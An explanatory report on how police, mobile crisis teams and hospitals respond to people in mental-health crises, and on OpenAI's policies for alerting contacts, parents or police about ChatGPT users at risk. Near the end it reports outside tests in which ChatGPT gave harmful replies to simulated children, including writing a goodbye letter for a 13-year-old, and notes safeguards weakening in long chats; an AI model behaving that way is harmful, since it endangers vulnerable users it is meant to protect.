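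Brian Dunn, a civil rights lawyer, described to MindSite News how mental-health calls tend to escalate. Officers see a threat, shout orders and draw weapons. The person is frightened and may not understand the orders, and the officers take the lack of response for resistance.

### Who suffers it

Police use force on Black people in crisis out of proportion to their numbers. These are the shares that the MindSite and Medill team found in four cities:

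| City | Black share of population | Black share of people subjected to force after a mental-health call |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 27% | Two-thirds |
| Minneapolis | 19% | More than a third |
| Stockton, California | 13% | Almost a third |
| Portland, Oregon | 6% | Almost a fifth |

The article is inconsistent about how widespread the pattern was. It reports a disparity in 13 of 16 cities, but also that only 13 cities supplied data on race and that Cincinnati, where police recorded 37 uses of force, all on white people, was an exception. Either way, nearly every city with data showed a disparity.

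A comparison with the whole population cannot show whether police treat Black people more harshly once they arrive. In Chicago, most mental-health calls came from mainly Black neighbourhoods, where residents have fewer places to get help before they call the police. More calls would lead to more use of force even if officers treated everyone alike. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know the race of everyone police visited, including people they used no force on.

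National data on shootings are more mixed. Across all police killings in 2025, Campaign Zero found that Black people died at 2.6 times the rate of white people. Ward and colleagues found a smaller disparity in shootings that involved mental health, where Black people made up about 20% of those whose race they could establish, compared with 33% in other shootings.

The researchers offer two explanations. Black Americans have lower recorded rates of psychiatric disorder, and journalists may be more likely to mention mental illness when the person shot is white. If the second explanation is right, the data understate the disparity. Race was also unknown for a fifth of the people in the mental-health cases.

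### Two visits

In 2010, police in Portland went to check on Aaron Campbell, a Black man in a suicidal crisis, and an officer shot him dead with an AR-15 rifle. A grand jury found the shooting justified. The police chief fired the officer and suspended others at the scene, but the officer got his job back in 2016. The death prompted a federal investigation, and in 2012 the Justice Department sued the city over excessive force against people in mental-health crises. The city settled in 2014 and accepted independent monitoring. The five Portland deaths mentioned above all came after that settlement.

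Kabira Yakini's case ended less badly but is closer to what an AI company would face, because the person who reported her had only seen her words online. In January 2024, Yakini, a yoga instructor in Louisville, Kentucky, went live on Facebook after a hard year and said she wished that she and her children could leave this earth without pain. A viewer thought she was about to act and reported it, and police came to her door.

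Yakini told the officers that she was not planning to hurt herself, and that her sister was on the way and would go to the hospital with her. They insisted on taking her themselves. Her phone recorded an officer pushing through the door and throwing her to the ground, where she hit her head. They drove her to a hospital in a police car. She had left the hospital by the next day, and says the encounter left her depressed.

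The viewer had some reason to worry, because Yakini had mentioned her children as well as herself. But Yakini had offered the officers a milder way of getting the same result, and they refused it. Louisville had a programme that sends clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that she had not qualified for it because a third party had made the call. The same rule could exclude a user if a company called 911 about them.

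### What follows at the hospital

Many people whom police pick up in a crisis are taken to a hospital, whether or not they want to go. How often this happens varies by city. According to PPIC, San Diego police report that more than 4% of all their stops and other recorded encounters lead to a psychiatric hold, while police in Fresno and San Jose report less than 1%.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, cites an estimate of about 1.2 million involuntary hospitalisations in the United States each year. It examines these hospitalisations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

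A relative or neighbour there who is worried about someone calls a public hotline, and an official decides whether the case warrants an evaluation. Police officers and doctors don't need this official's approval. Police take the person to an emergency department, sometimes in handcuffs, where a doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, should see them within two hours. The doctor can order a hold of up to five days, and hospital staff may use physical restraints or call the police to enforce it. A court can then extend the stay by 20 days, and later by 90 or 180.

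Doctors in the study ordered a hold in 78% of the cases that reached evaluation, though 63% of those holds lasted five days or less.

A typical inpatient stay in the county also costs about $8,400, based on a rate of about $670 a day and the 12.5-day stay typical in Medicaid records. Emanuel and colleagues could not observe how much patients paid themselves, but they cite research showing that the cost can be a serious financial shock, especially for the uninsured.

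People also lose income. Over half of those evaluated had held a job in the previous year, and few can ring their employer before they are locked in a ward. Among patients for whom hospitalisation was a close decision, being hospitalised cut earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter, or 19% of the average among people who had been working. The loss seems to fall mainly on people whose stay was extended by a court. Hospitalisation also made people with no recent history of homelessness more likely to enter a shelter.

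### Does forced hospitalisation make people safer?

Emanuel and colleagues wanted to measure whether these stays stop people from harming themselves or others, as the law intends. Simply comparing patients who were hospitalised with those who were not would mislead, as it would with dispatches by crisis lines, because doctors try to keep the patients in most danger. The researchers needed two groups of patients who differed only in whether they were hospitalised.

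They found something close to this in the way emergency departments share out work. The next free doctor takes the most urgent case on the list, so two similar patients on the same shift may get a strict doctor or a lenient one more or less by chance. The gap between doctors was wide. One near the lenient end hospitalised 64% of patients and one near the strict end 93%. If the strict doctors' patients do worse afterwards, the extra hospitalisations are the likely cause. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

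effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcomes between strict and lenient doctors' patients ÷ difference in their hospitalisation rates

Suppose strict doctors hospitalise ten more patients in every hundred, and the death rate among all their patients is 0.1 percentage points higher. The estimated effect of hospitalisation is then 0.1 ÷ 0.10, or one percentage point. This estimate applies only to patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. These cases, which the researchers call judgment calls, made up about 43% of the sample.

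The data cover 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals, from June 2014 to the end of 2023. For judgment-call patients, the results over the next three months were as follows:

| Outcome within three months | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 11 in 1,000 | 21 in 1,000 |
| Charge for a violent crime | 33 in 1,000 | 59 in 1,000 |

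Hospitalisation nearly doubled both of the risks it was meant to reduce. The researchers think lost work and housing are part of the reason. They found no sign that hospitalised patients got more outpatient care afterwards, and little evidence that patients overdosed because time without drugs had lowered their tolerance.

This is the strongest evidence available on the question, but it doesn't cover patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, for whom a stay may well save lives. Allegheny County also hospitalises an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, perhaps because a former patient shot several people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. The patients its doctors disagree about may therefore be milder cases than those elsewhere, and borderline patients in a county that hospitalised fewer people might benefit from a stay.

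The study's outcome measures are also imperfect, because they count accidental overdoses as self-harm and a criminal charge doesn't prove a crime. The study found no effect on violent charges among people referred by police, but the researchers suspect that police arrest some of the people doctors release, which would hide a difference. The design also assumes that the choice of emergency doctor affects a patient only through the decision to hospitalise. No test can prove this, but it is more plausible because different doctors treat patients on the ward.

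The county, which employs one of the three researchers, accepted the findings. Its human-services department acknowledged in a statement that the current system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" (Allegheny County DHS, 2025).

Earlier studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Emanuel and colleagues cite one in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, though sicker patients may also face more coercion. Another study, of Californians who came to emergency departments after self-harm, found no clear evidence that admission reduced the risk of suicide.

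The Allegheny result gives companies reason to doubt that an uncertain case is safe once it reaches a hospital. The result does not apply exactly to chatbot users, because a hotline official, a police officer or a doctor had already judged that the people in the study needed an evaluation, whereas nobody has met a flagged user in person. How much weight a company should give these harms when deciding whether to act without consent depends on what else it could do.

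### When police are needed

In Ward and colleagues' data, 81% of the people police shot in mental-health cases were reported to have threatened someone else. Nearly half had a gun, and a quarter had a knife. Only 10%, about 41 people a year, showed suicidal or self-harming behaviour alone.

An unarmed crew can't safely handle some of these situations. In April 2026, Boston police shot and killed a man who, they said, had attacked first responders with a sword. If a user writes that he is outside his former partner's house with a loaded gun, the partner needs someone who can stop him. Police can also help remove a gun before it is used. Twenty-one states and Washington, DC, have laws that let police or others ask a court to temporarily take firearms from a person who poses an extreme risk to themselves or someone else. Even Rapport and Weerasinghe, who want far fewer police at mental-health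 crises, describe mobile crisis teams that bring police along when the risk is high.

The 81% overstates the case somewhat. It comes largely from news reports, which rely on police accounts, and it includes people who charged at officers. Some of those threats may have been reactions to the police that would not have happened if somebody else had come.

The arrival of armed officers is what endangers some suicidal people. News reports or police described 382 of the people in the data, or 16%, as trying to get officers to kill them, and 64% of those shootings were fatal. If a user has written about dying that way, that should count as a reason against sending police alone, even if the user has a weapon.

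A clinician or other non-police responder was present at 21 of the 2,454 shootings. Clinicians may calm people down, or they may just seldom go to the calls where police open fire. Sending police is easiest to justify when a weapon or another person's safety is involved. Somebody alone at home who has swallowed pills needs a paramedic, and an armed officer adds little unless a locked door has to be forced open.

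## Whether crisis teams without police do better

On the calls dispatchers give them, mobile crisis teams seem to lead to fewer arrests and involuntary holds than police do. Dispatchers usually don't send the teams to people who have a weapon or need urgent medical care. The main evaluations don't show whether the teams also prevent more suicides.

### How a team works on a call

Most teams have two people. One is usually a licensed clinician, according to NRI's *Mobile Crisis Teams, 2024* (2025), a survey of state mental-health agencies. The other may be a medic or a peer specialist, a trained worker who has lived through mental illness or addiction.

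LAist's *They answer the call for Californians in mental distress* describes a typical visit. A mother in Glendale, California, asked for help because her 37-year-old daughter was hearing voices and had refused food and water for several days. A clinician and a peer specialist arrived in an unmarked minivan, wearing ordinary clothes. After more than an hour, the daughter drank some water and agreed to go to a hospital for fluids, where she accepted a psychiatric evaluation. When the team followed up two days later, the mother said her daughter was eating again.

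CAHOOTS, a crisis response programme in Eugene, Oregon, that began in 1989 and became a model for other cities, sent a medic and a crisis worker in a van full of emergency supplies. *Mobile Crisis Response Teams Support Better Policing* (Davis, Norris and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The medic was usually an emergency medical technician, who could treat minor injuries, give oxygen or reverse an opioid overdose. New staff did 500 hours of supervised field training. Crews carried no weapons, wore no uniform and could not arrest anyone.

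Dispatchers decide which calls a team gets. In Denver, 911 operators could send the STAR (Support Team Assistance Response) van to calls about suicidal people, welfare checks, intoxication, trespassing and a few other problems. The van could go only if there was no sign of weapons, threats, violence or serious medical need (Dee and Pyne, 2022, *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises*). Eugene's rules kept CAHOOTS from going alone to any call that involved a crime or possible danger.

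These rules exclude many of the people a crisis line would judge to be at imminent risk. Somebody holding a gun is excluded because of the weapon, and somebody who has swallowed pills is excluded because they need medical care. A person who plans to act tonight but hasn't started could still get a team.

Crisis teams sometimes go to calls involving a weapon, but police usually come too. Ryan Mattson, who leads the team in Bozeman, Montana, said in KFF Health News' *Despite Their Successes, Some Mobile Crisis Response Teams Are in Crisis* that he had gone to calls where people had barricaded themselves in with a gun. His job on those calls included advising the police negotiators.

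In Eugene, when both police and CAHOOTS went to a call, police arrived first 88% of the time. Police checked that the scene was safe, and the CAHOOTS team typically stayed after they left. Dispatchers sent police to join a team already at the scene on at most 3.5% of CAHOOTS calls, and fewer than 1% of all CAHOOTS calls led to an arrest after police were sent in this way.

Other places rely on police more. Nineteen states told NRI how often a team's visit ended in police involvement or an arrest. The median was 1.3%, but one state reported 29%. In South Carolina, every team goes out with police.

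A team without police may also be able to override a refusal. The county team that now covers Eugene can take a person to hospital involuntarily, which CAHOOTS could not do, though a supervisor there described this as a last resort (Wilk (2025), in *Eugene after CAHOOTS*). A company that requests a mobile crisis team to avoid coercion therefore needs to know what the local team is allowed to do.

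### Crime, arrests and involuntary holds

Denver tested STAR from June to November 2020 in eight of its 36 police precincts, on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. The team went to 748 incidents. Dee and Pyne compared the change in recorded offences in those eight precincts with the change in the other 28. Reports of the minor offences STAR was meant to affect, such as trespassing and disorderly conduct, fell by 34% relative to the other precincts. They detected no change in more serious crime.

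Part of that fall was automatic. Only police record offences, so when a van goes instead of a patrol car, nobody writes one down. Dee and Pyne tried to work out whether this could explain the whole effect:

offences the team's visits could have kept off the books = 748 incidents × 1.4 offences per incident ≈ 1,047

estimated total reduction = 84.3 offences per precinct per month × 0.34 × 8 precincts × 6 months ≈ 1,376

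The total is larger by about 330, and minor offences also fell at times when the van was not running. Dee and Pyne take both facts as signs that actual crime fell. *Alternative Crisis Response*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds research in this field, offers another explanation, that serious crime surged at the same time and probably drew police away from minor offences in those precincts. That could also have lowered the count when no van was on duty.

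The Eugene study, first released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, has more evidence on what happens to the person in crisis. From 2014, CAHOOTS expanded in five steps to new hours and to the neighbouring city of Springfield. After each step, Davis and colleagues compared 911 calls in the affected city with calls at the same hours in the other city. The expansions raised the share of 911 calls that a team attended by 7.5 percentage points. They divided the change in the arrest rate by that increase, as in the Allegheny County study, and estimated that a team's visit cut the chance of an arrest on these calls by 24 percentage points, from about 32% to about 8%.

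The study's broad definition of "arrest" also includes police detaining somebody under Oregon's mental-health law or holding an intoxicated person until they are sober. Mental-health holds account for 15 of the 24 points and detox holds for another five. The study is therefore mostly about involuntary detention, so it is more relevant to suicidal users than it first appears.

If forced hospital stays harm patients who are borderline cases for commitment, as they seemed to in Allegheny County, avoiding these holds probably helped many of the people involved. But some may have needed a hospital, and the researchers did not track their health. CAHOOTS could also drive willing people to hospital, so fewer holds does not necessarily mean fewer hospital visits.

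The team went instead of officers on about 40% of the extra visits and with them on the other 60%. Davis and colleagues estimate that the reduction in arrests came largely from the joint calls, where an arrest had been more likely to begin with. The study therefore supports giving police a team they can hand people over to more strongly than it supports keeping police away from crisis calls.

Adding capacity later made much less difference, apparently because dispatchers were already sending the teams where they helped most. This finding comes from comparing calls that came in when few teams were busy with calls at similar times when more were busy. The extra visits reduced arrests by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. About half of the callers who received these visits would otherwise have had no response.

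People in Eugene still disagree about how much police work CAHOOTS replaced. City police estimated in 2022 that it diverted 3% to 8% of calls, while researchers at the University of Oregon put the figure at 18%, according to OPB's *UO researchers* (2026). Their other measures range up to 50%, the share for calls that either service could have handled. Davis and colleagues found that by the end of the study, teams attended only 8% of 911 calls, often alongside police.

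A programme in Durham, North Carolina, had similar results. Davis and colleagues report that Ba and colleagues (2025) found the programme's responses reduced arrests by 56%. The programme combined clinicians on the phone, unarmed teams and co-responder teams, so the overall reduction can't be credited to unarmed teams alone.

### When an officer comes with the clinician

The evidence for co-responder teams is weaker. In Indianapolis, a police officer with crisis training, a clinician and a paramedic listened to the police radio and chose which calls to join. *Evaluation of a Police–Mental Health Co-response Team Relative to Traditional Police Response* (2021) compared 313 people the team saw in one police district between August and December 2017 with 315 people who got the usual police response in another district. The researchers matched the two groups on the type and date of the call and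 on each person's age, race and sex.

| Outcome | Co-responder team | Usual police response |
|---|---|---|
| Booked into jail within 24 hours | 5% | 9% |
| Detained in hospital involuntarily | 26% | 25% |
| Any contact with the ambulance service within a year | 46% | 32% |

The difference in jail bookings came from Black participants, of whom 3% were booked after a visit from the team and 15% after a usual response. Over the following year, however, the two groups as a whole were equally likely to go to jail.

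The result for hospital detention matters more to an AI company. About one person in four was detained whichever response they got, so adding a clinician did not reduce involuntary stays. The rise in ambulance contacts could mean that people had more crises or that they had become more willing to ask for help. The groups also came from different districts and were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

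### Suicide and injury

Neither the Denver nor the Indianapolis study used suicide or injury as an outcome. The Indianapolis study excluded two people who were dead when responders arrived. Davis and colleagues examined use of force and people found dead on arrival in Eugene, but both were so rare that the team's visits could have changed their frequency without the data showing it.

Studies of this size would be unlikely to detect such effects in any case. At the working figure of five fatal police shootings per million mental-health calls, STAR's 748 incidents would have produced about 0.004 deaths if police had gone to all of them. Suicide is more common, but still rare. If the 313 people in Indianapolis had died of suicide or overdose at the same rate as the borderline patients whom Allegheny County's doctors released, there would have been three or four deaths within three months, which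 is too few to compare two kinds of response.

State records do not fill the gap, because few states track whether their crisis services prevent suicide. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025) reports that only eight states measure whether these services reduce suicide attempts or deaths, while 17 measure whether they reduce psychiatric hospitalisation. On average, states report that teams resolve 64% of crises on the spot and that 15% of visits end with a trip to an emergency department. A crisis counts as resolved if the person did not need more intensive care straight away, so the 64% figure does not show whether people were safe a month later.

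LAist cites a small Michigan study that found clinical teams can prevent emergency department visits, and a Californian analysis that found similar programmes reduced unnecessary psychiatric holds. The Indianapolis paper cites an earlier study in which a co-responder team's visits were less likely to end in psychiatric hospitalisation, the opposite of what the paper's own result might suggest.

There are individual accounts of crisis teams helping people on the point of suicide. Rebecca Hill told Wilk that in 2006 she was on top of a parking garage in Eugene, ready to jump, when a passer-by called CAHOOTS. The crew arrived almost at once, talked to her for over an hour and drove her to a treatment centre. Her account shows that a team without police can handle an extreme case, but not how often such teams succeed or whether a patient police officer would have done as well.

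### Where and when a team can come

In 2024, states and territories had 2,448 mobile crisis teams, which served about 1.05 million people. Teams were available statewide in 34 states, according to NRI's survey, although a chart in the same report shows 32. In 28 states, all teams worked around the clock. The number of teams ranged from one in Arkansas to 462 in California, and 38 states named staff shortages as a barrier to expanding coverage.

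Many of these teams work with police. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Determination is the Pathway to Liberation*, written with two disability and legal groups, identified more than 150 programmes that do not send police first or automatically. Most are in towns and cities. The report profiles eight but did not evaluate how well they work, and one of them, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so far offers only a phone line. The hours and crews of the others vary a good deal:

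| Programme | Crew | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego County | Clinician, case manager, peer specialist | Always |
| New Orleans | Peer specialist and behavioural-health worker | Always |
| Franklin County, Ohio | Clinician and peer specialist | Always |
| New Haven, Connecticut | Social worker and peer specialist | 8 a.m. to 3 a.m. |
| Denver (STAR) | Clinician and medic | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. |
| Oakland (MACRO) | Medic and community specialist | 6:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. |
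| Oakland (MH First) | Nurse or medic, crisis worker, security person | Fridays and Saturdays, 2 p.m. to 2 a.m. |

Chicago's CARE team has expanded to the whole city but does not work nights, weekends or holidays, according to MindSite News' *CARE Team Expands a Nonviolent Mental Health Crisis Response To All Chicago* (2026). The team could not visit someone who tells a chatbot at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that they want to die.

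Even an available team may take a long time to arrive. Of the 39 states that gave NRI a target response time for cities and suburbs, 30 had chosen 60 minutes. Only 16 states gave a target for rural areas, and ten of those allow two hours. In Eugene, Davis and colleagues found that the actual wait averaged 64 minutes when CAHOOTS went alone, compared with 24 minutes for police alone. CAHOOTS had fewer vehicles and got less urgent calls, so these averages do not show how long it would have taken to reach somebody on a roof. Still, an hour's wait is far too long for a person who has already taken an overdose, and it may be too long for one who has stopped replying.

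Some 988 centres cannot send a crisis team. All centres can in 17 states, some can in 10, and none can in 18. This limits what a company can achieve by connecting a user to 988.

### Closures and funding

CAHOOTS stopped operating in Eugene on 7 April 2025. White Bird Clinic, the nonprofit that ran it, said in *Mobile Crisis Responses Changes in Eugene Beginning April 7* (2025), a joint announcement with the city, that it could not afford to run a full service there. The city's contract had covered only about 40% of the cost. White Bird had planned to cut the service from 24 hours a day to two shifts a week, but it and the city ended the contract instead. A company that listed CAHOOTS in March 2025 as Eugene's alternative to police would have had an outdated listing within weeks.

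The county's own team remained, but it did not yet work around the clock. It had planned to do so by the end of June 2025. In November 2026, *Mobile Crisis Services of Lane County expands hours, now operating 24/7* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the team had moved to 24-hour service. The team covers most of the county, but it concentrates on acute crises because Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, does not pay for the outreach that CAHOOTS also did.

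Eugene did not bring back a CAHOOTS-style service. In April 2026 it chose a programme of peer navigators, who connect vulnerable people to services, over a proposal from former White Bird employees (OPB's *Eugene announces new peer navigation program following loss of CAHOOTS* (2026)). CAHOOTS kept running in Springfield, but by November 2026 that contract was also winding down and the city was inviting new bids (Schrock-Clevenger's *Springfield opens new bid process for mobile crisis services* (2026)). White Bird could apply again.

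Teams elsewhere have similar money problems. Those in Great Falls and Billings, Montana, have closed. KFF Health News reports that Montana's Medicaid programme pays teams for time spent on calls, but not for time spent waiting for calls or writing them up. Fire departments, by contrast, don't depend on payments for each fire. Missoula's team costs $1.4 million a year, and Medicaid was covering only about a fifth of that.

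California faces the largest cut. It made mobile crisis care a statewide Medicaid benefit in 2023, when the federal government offered to pay 85% of the cost instead of the usual 50%. The higher rate ends on 31 December 2026, according to DHCS, the state's Medicaid agency, and authority for the current benefit runs out three months later. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in 2026 to let counties choose whether to keep the service and pay for it themselves. The counties' association put the extra cost at $169 million a year (Times of San Diego, 2026). San Joaquin County's behavioural-health director told LAist that the change could leave fewer teams, working only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.

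## What AI companies do when a user is in danger

OpenAI tells police about some ChatGPT users who threaten other people, but apparently not about adults who threaten only themselves. It points those adults to crisis lines and, since May 2026, may also message a friend or relative they have chosen. For teenagers, it alerts a parent. The company has announced these rules piecemeal since August 2025. In late 2026 they appear to stand as follows:

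| User | Who at OpenAI reads the conversation | Whom OpenAI tells | Does OpenAI contact police or emergency services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal adult without a trusted contact | Apparently nobody | Nobody | No, under a rule from August 2025 |
| Suicidal adult with a trusted contact | Trained reviewers | The contact | No, under the same rule |
| Suicidal teenager with a linked parent | Trained reviewers | The parent | Promised in September 2025 as a last resort; current status unclear |
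| Anyone who threatens others | Trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation of serious cases | Police | Yes, if the risk is imminent and credible |

### From a message to a human reviewer

ChatGPT itself responds first. OpenAI trains it to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, answer supportively and direct the user to a crisis line. Separate software scans conversations for signs of danger. According to OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety, this software includes reasoning models and classifiers, which sort text into categories.

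When the software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case for deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The April post describes this process for violence, but human review is more limited for suicidal users. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for people who seemed to be planning to harm others. It extended review to teenagers at risk of self-harm that September and, in May 2026, to adults who had named a trusted contact. A suicidal adult who hasn't named a contact apparently still gets no human review.

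The number of cases is one likely reason. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, they would need 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. Pulitzer Center's undated story *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

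Very few of those 1.2 million people will die that week. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, feared that as many as 1,500 people a week worldwide might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT and then killing themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. Even if the software flagged all 1,500, they would make up about one in 800 flagged users.

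Danger can also build up slowly. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might name a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. The company has since added safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries improved ChatGPT's score for safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether reviewers learn of more users who are in danger.

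### Suicidal adults

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" to respect users' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same position a week later.

The rule probably still stands. OpenAI has neither repeated nor withdrawn it in its main posts on the subject since then, and everything it has announced for adults is consistent with it. But by saying "currently", OpenAI described its practice without committing to keep it, so anyone relying on the rule should ask OpenAI whether it still applies.

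AI companies refer most suicidal adults to a helpline. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that a small message such as "Help is available" may appear because of what the user types, or because of a web page they are viewing in OpenAI's browser, Atlas. A partner, ThroughLine, provides the helplines, which depend on the user's location. OpenAI does not send the conversation to the crisis line, and the counsellor cannot see the user's account. This protects privacy, but it falls well short of a warm handoff because the user has to explain everything again to a stranger.

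A user who follows the suggestion to contact a crisis line can also end up dealing with police. In the US, the 988 Lifeline's rules require dispatching emergency services without consent as a last resort. OpenAI discloses that a crisis line may involve emergency services if someone is in immediate danger, but only in the answers to common questions on its help page. A user who has just read that OpenAI keeps their conversation private could easily miss that the crisis line follows different rules.

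OpenAI's rule on self-harm covers only law-enforcement referrals, in which the company itself decides to pass information about a user to police. Police can also request user data from OpenAI. The company's policy on these requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows disclosure without legal process if it believes in good faith that a person is in danger of death or serious physical injury. That wording seems to cover a suicidal user whose family has called the police.

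Such requests are rare. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact is the only route by which OpenAI has said it will tell somebody else about a suicidal adult. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 7 May 2026, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives further details. It works in five steps:

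1. **Enrolment.** The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address and, ideally, a phone number. The person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose somebody else.
2. **Detection.** Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
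3. **Warning.** ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
4. **Human review.** Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. **Notice.** If the reviewers think it is, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

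The notice gives the user's name and says that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It includes no quotes or transcript. It asks the contact to reach out, links to advice on how to do so, and says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. A contact who fears immediate danger should call emergency services or a crisis line.

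OpenAI says it will not send a conversation for human review or notify the user's contact without first warning the user. The warning gives the user some time to call the contact and explain in their own words, or to stop typing. Users can remove a contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain what happens if they do so while reviewers are still reading the conversation.

An hour is slow in an emergency, even if it is quick for a company that has to read a private conversation carefully. The contact still has to see the message, and may be asleep or at work. For somebody who has already taken an overdose, the process could easily take too long. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system, and tells users not to rely on it alone for safety.

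The contact also has very little information for deciding whether to call 911. The notice leaves out whether the user mentioned a method, a time or a weapon, so a contact who cannot reach the user may well call. Police could then arrive even though OpenAI never called them. But the contact at least knows the user and perhaps where they live, which OpenAI's reviewers may not.

Many users will never get this far, because the feature is optional and does not work in the shared accounts that OpenAI sells to businesses and universities. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up. Even someone who managed it would have to wait for the contact to accept. The feature therefore suits people who plan ahead and have someone they are willing to tell. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT,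 might not have named anyone.

### Teenagers and their parents

OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy for users under 18. Altman (2025) set out the rule in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* on 16 September. If a minor was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact their parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

OpenAI soon carried out the first half of its promise. *Introducing parental controls* (2025), published on 29 September, announced alerts to parents, but OpenAI was still working out when and how to contact police or other emergency services. As of October 2026, the help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains the alerts at length and tells parents to call emergency services if their child may be in immediate danger. It does not mention OpenAI making such a call, though that part of the promise may be in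 force.

OpenAI's alerts to parents work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. Alerts are then on by default, though they may take a few hours to start working. If the software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case. If they find a serious concern, the parent gets a brief description of it by email, text or push notification, but doesn't see any of the conversation. OpenAI expected some false alarms and decided it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

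Parents may now hear about two other dangers: behaviour that suggests disordered eating, which reviewers also check, and violence. Since July 2026, OpenAI has told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

A teenager whose parents haven't linked an account is harder to help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a version for teenagers if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. That changes how ChatGPT behaves, but it doesn't tell OpenAI who the parents are. Under Altman's rule, OpenAI may call the authorities if it can't reach a parent. If OpenAI applied the rule literally, police would be more likely to visit a teenager whose parents had never linked an account than one whose parents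 had.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, although OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18. After that, nobody receives an alert unless the user sets up Trusted Contact, so protection can lapse at about the age when many people leave home.

Outside tests suggest that the alerts often fail. A nonprofit posed as child users and found that ChatGPT almost never notified parents of an apparent crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In the same test, 41% of responses were harmful, and ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. In October, the Los Angeles Times had covered a report with a similar finding in Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to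 alert parents* (2026).

The November result is worrying but hard to interpret. Newsroom America does not give the number of conversations or explain how the testers set up the parents' accounts. A missing alert could mean that the software never flagged the conversation, or that a reviewer read it and decided not to tell anyone, and those failures need different remedies.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

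OpenAI changed its rule on violence after a former ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told police because it saw no imminent danger.

In April, Altman apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Families of the victims have sued the company.

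The rule itself was partly at fault in this case. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. A policy of waiting for imminent danger will miss some people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act. Banning the account stopped the user from talking to ChatGPT on it, but did not protect anybody in the town. The ban also ended the conversation in which OpenAI might have noticed the danger growing.

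OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk to others before it notifies police, but its reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Reviewers must therefore infer more, and they will presumably report more people who would never have hurt anyone.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that these concerned possible violence, so they should not be read as welfare checks on suicidal users.

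OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many involved a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell how much the looser criteria increased the total. Regular safety reports, which the company has promised from early 2027, may fill some of these gaps.

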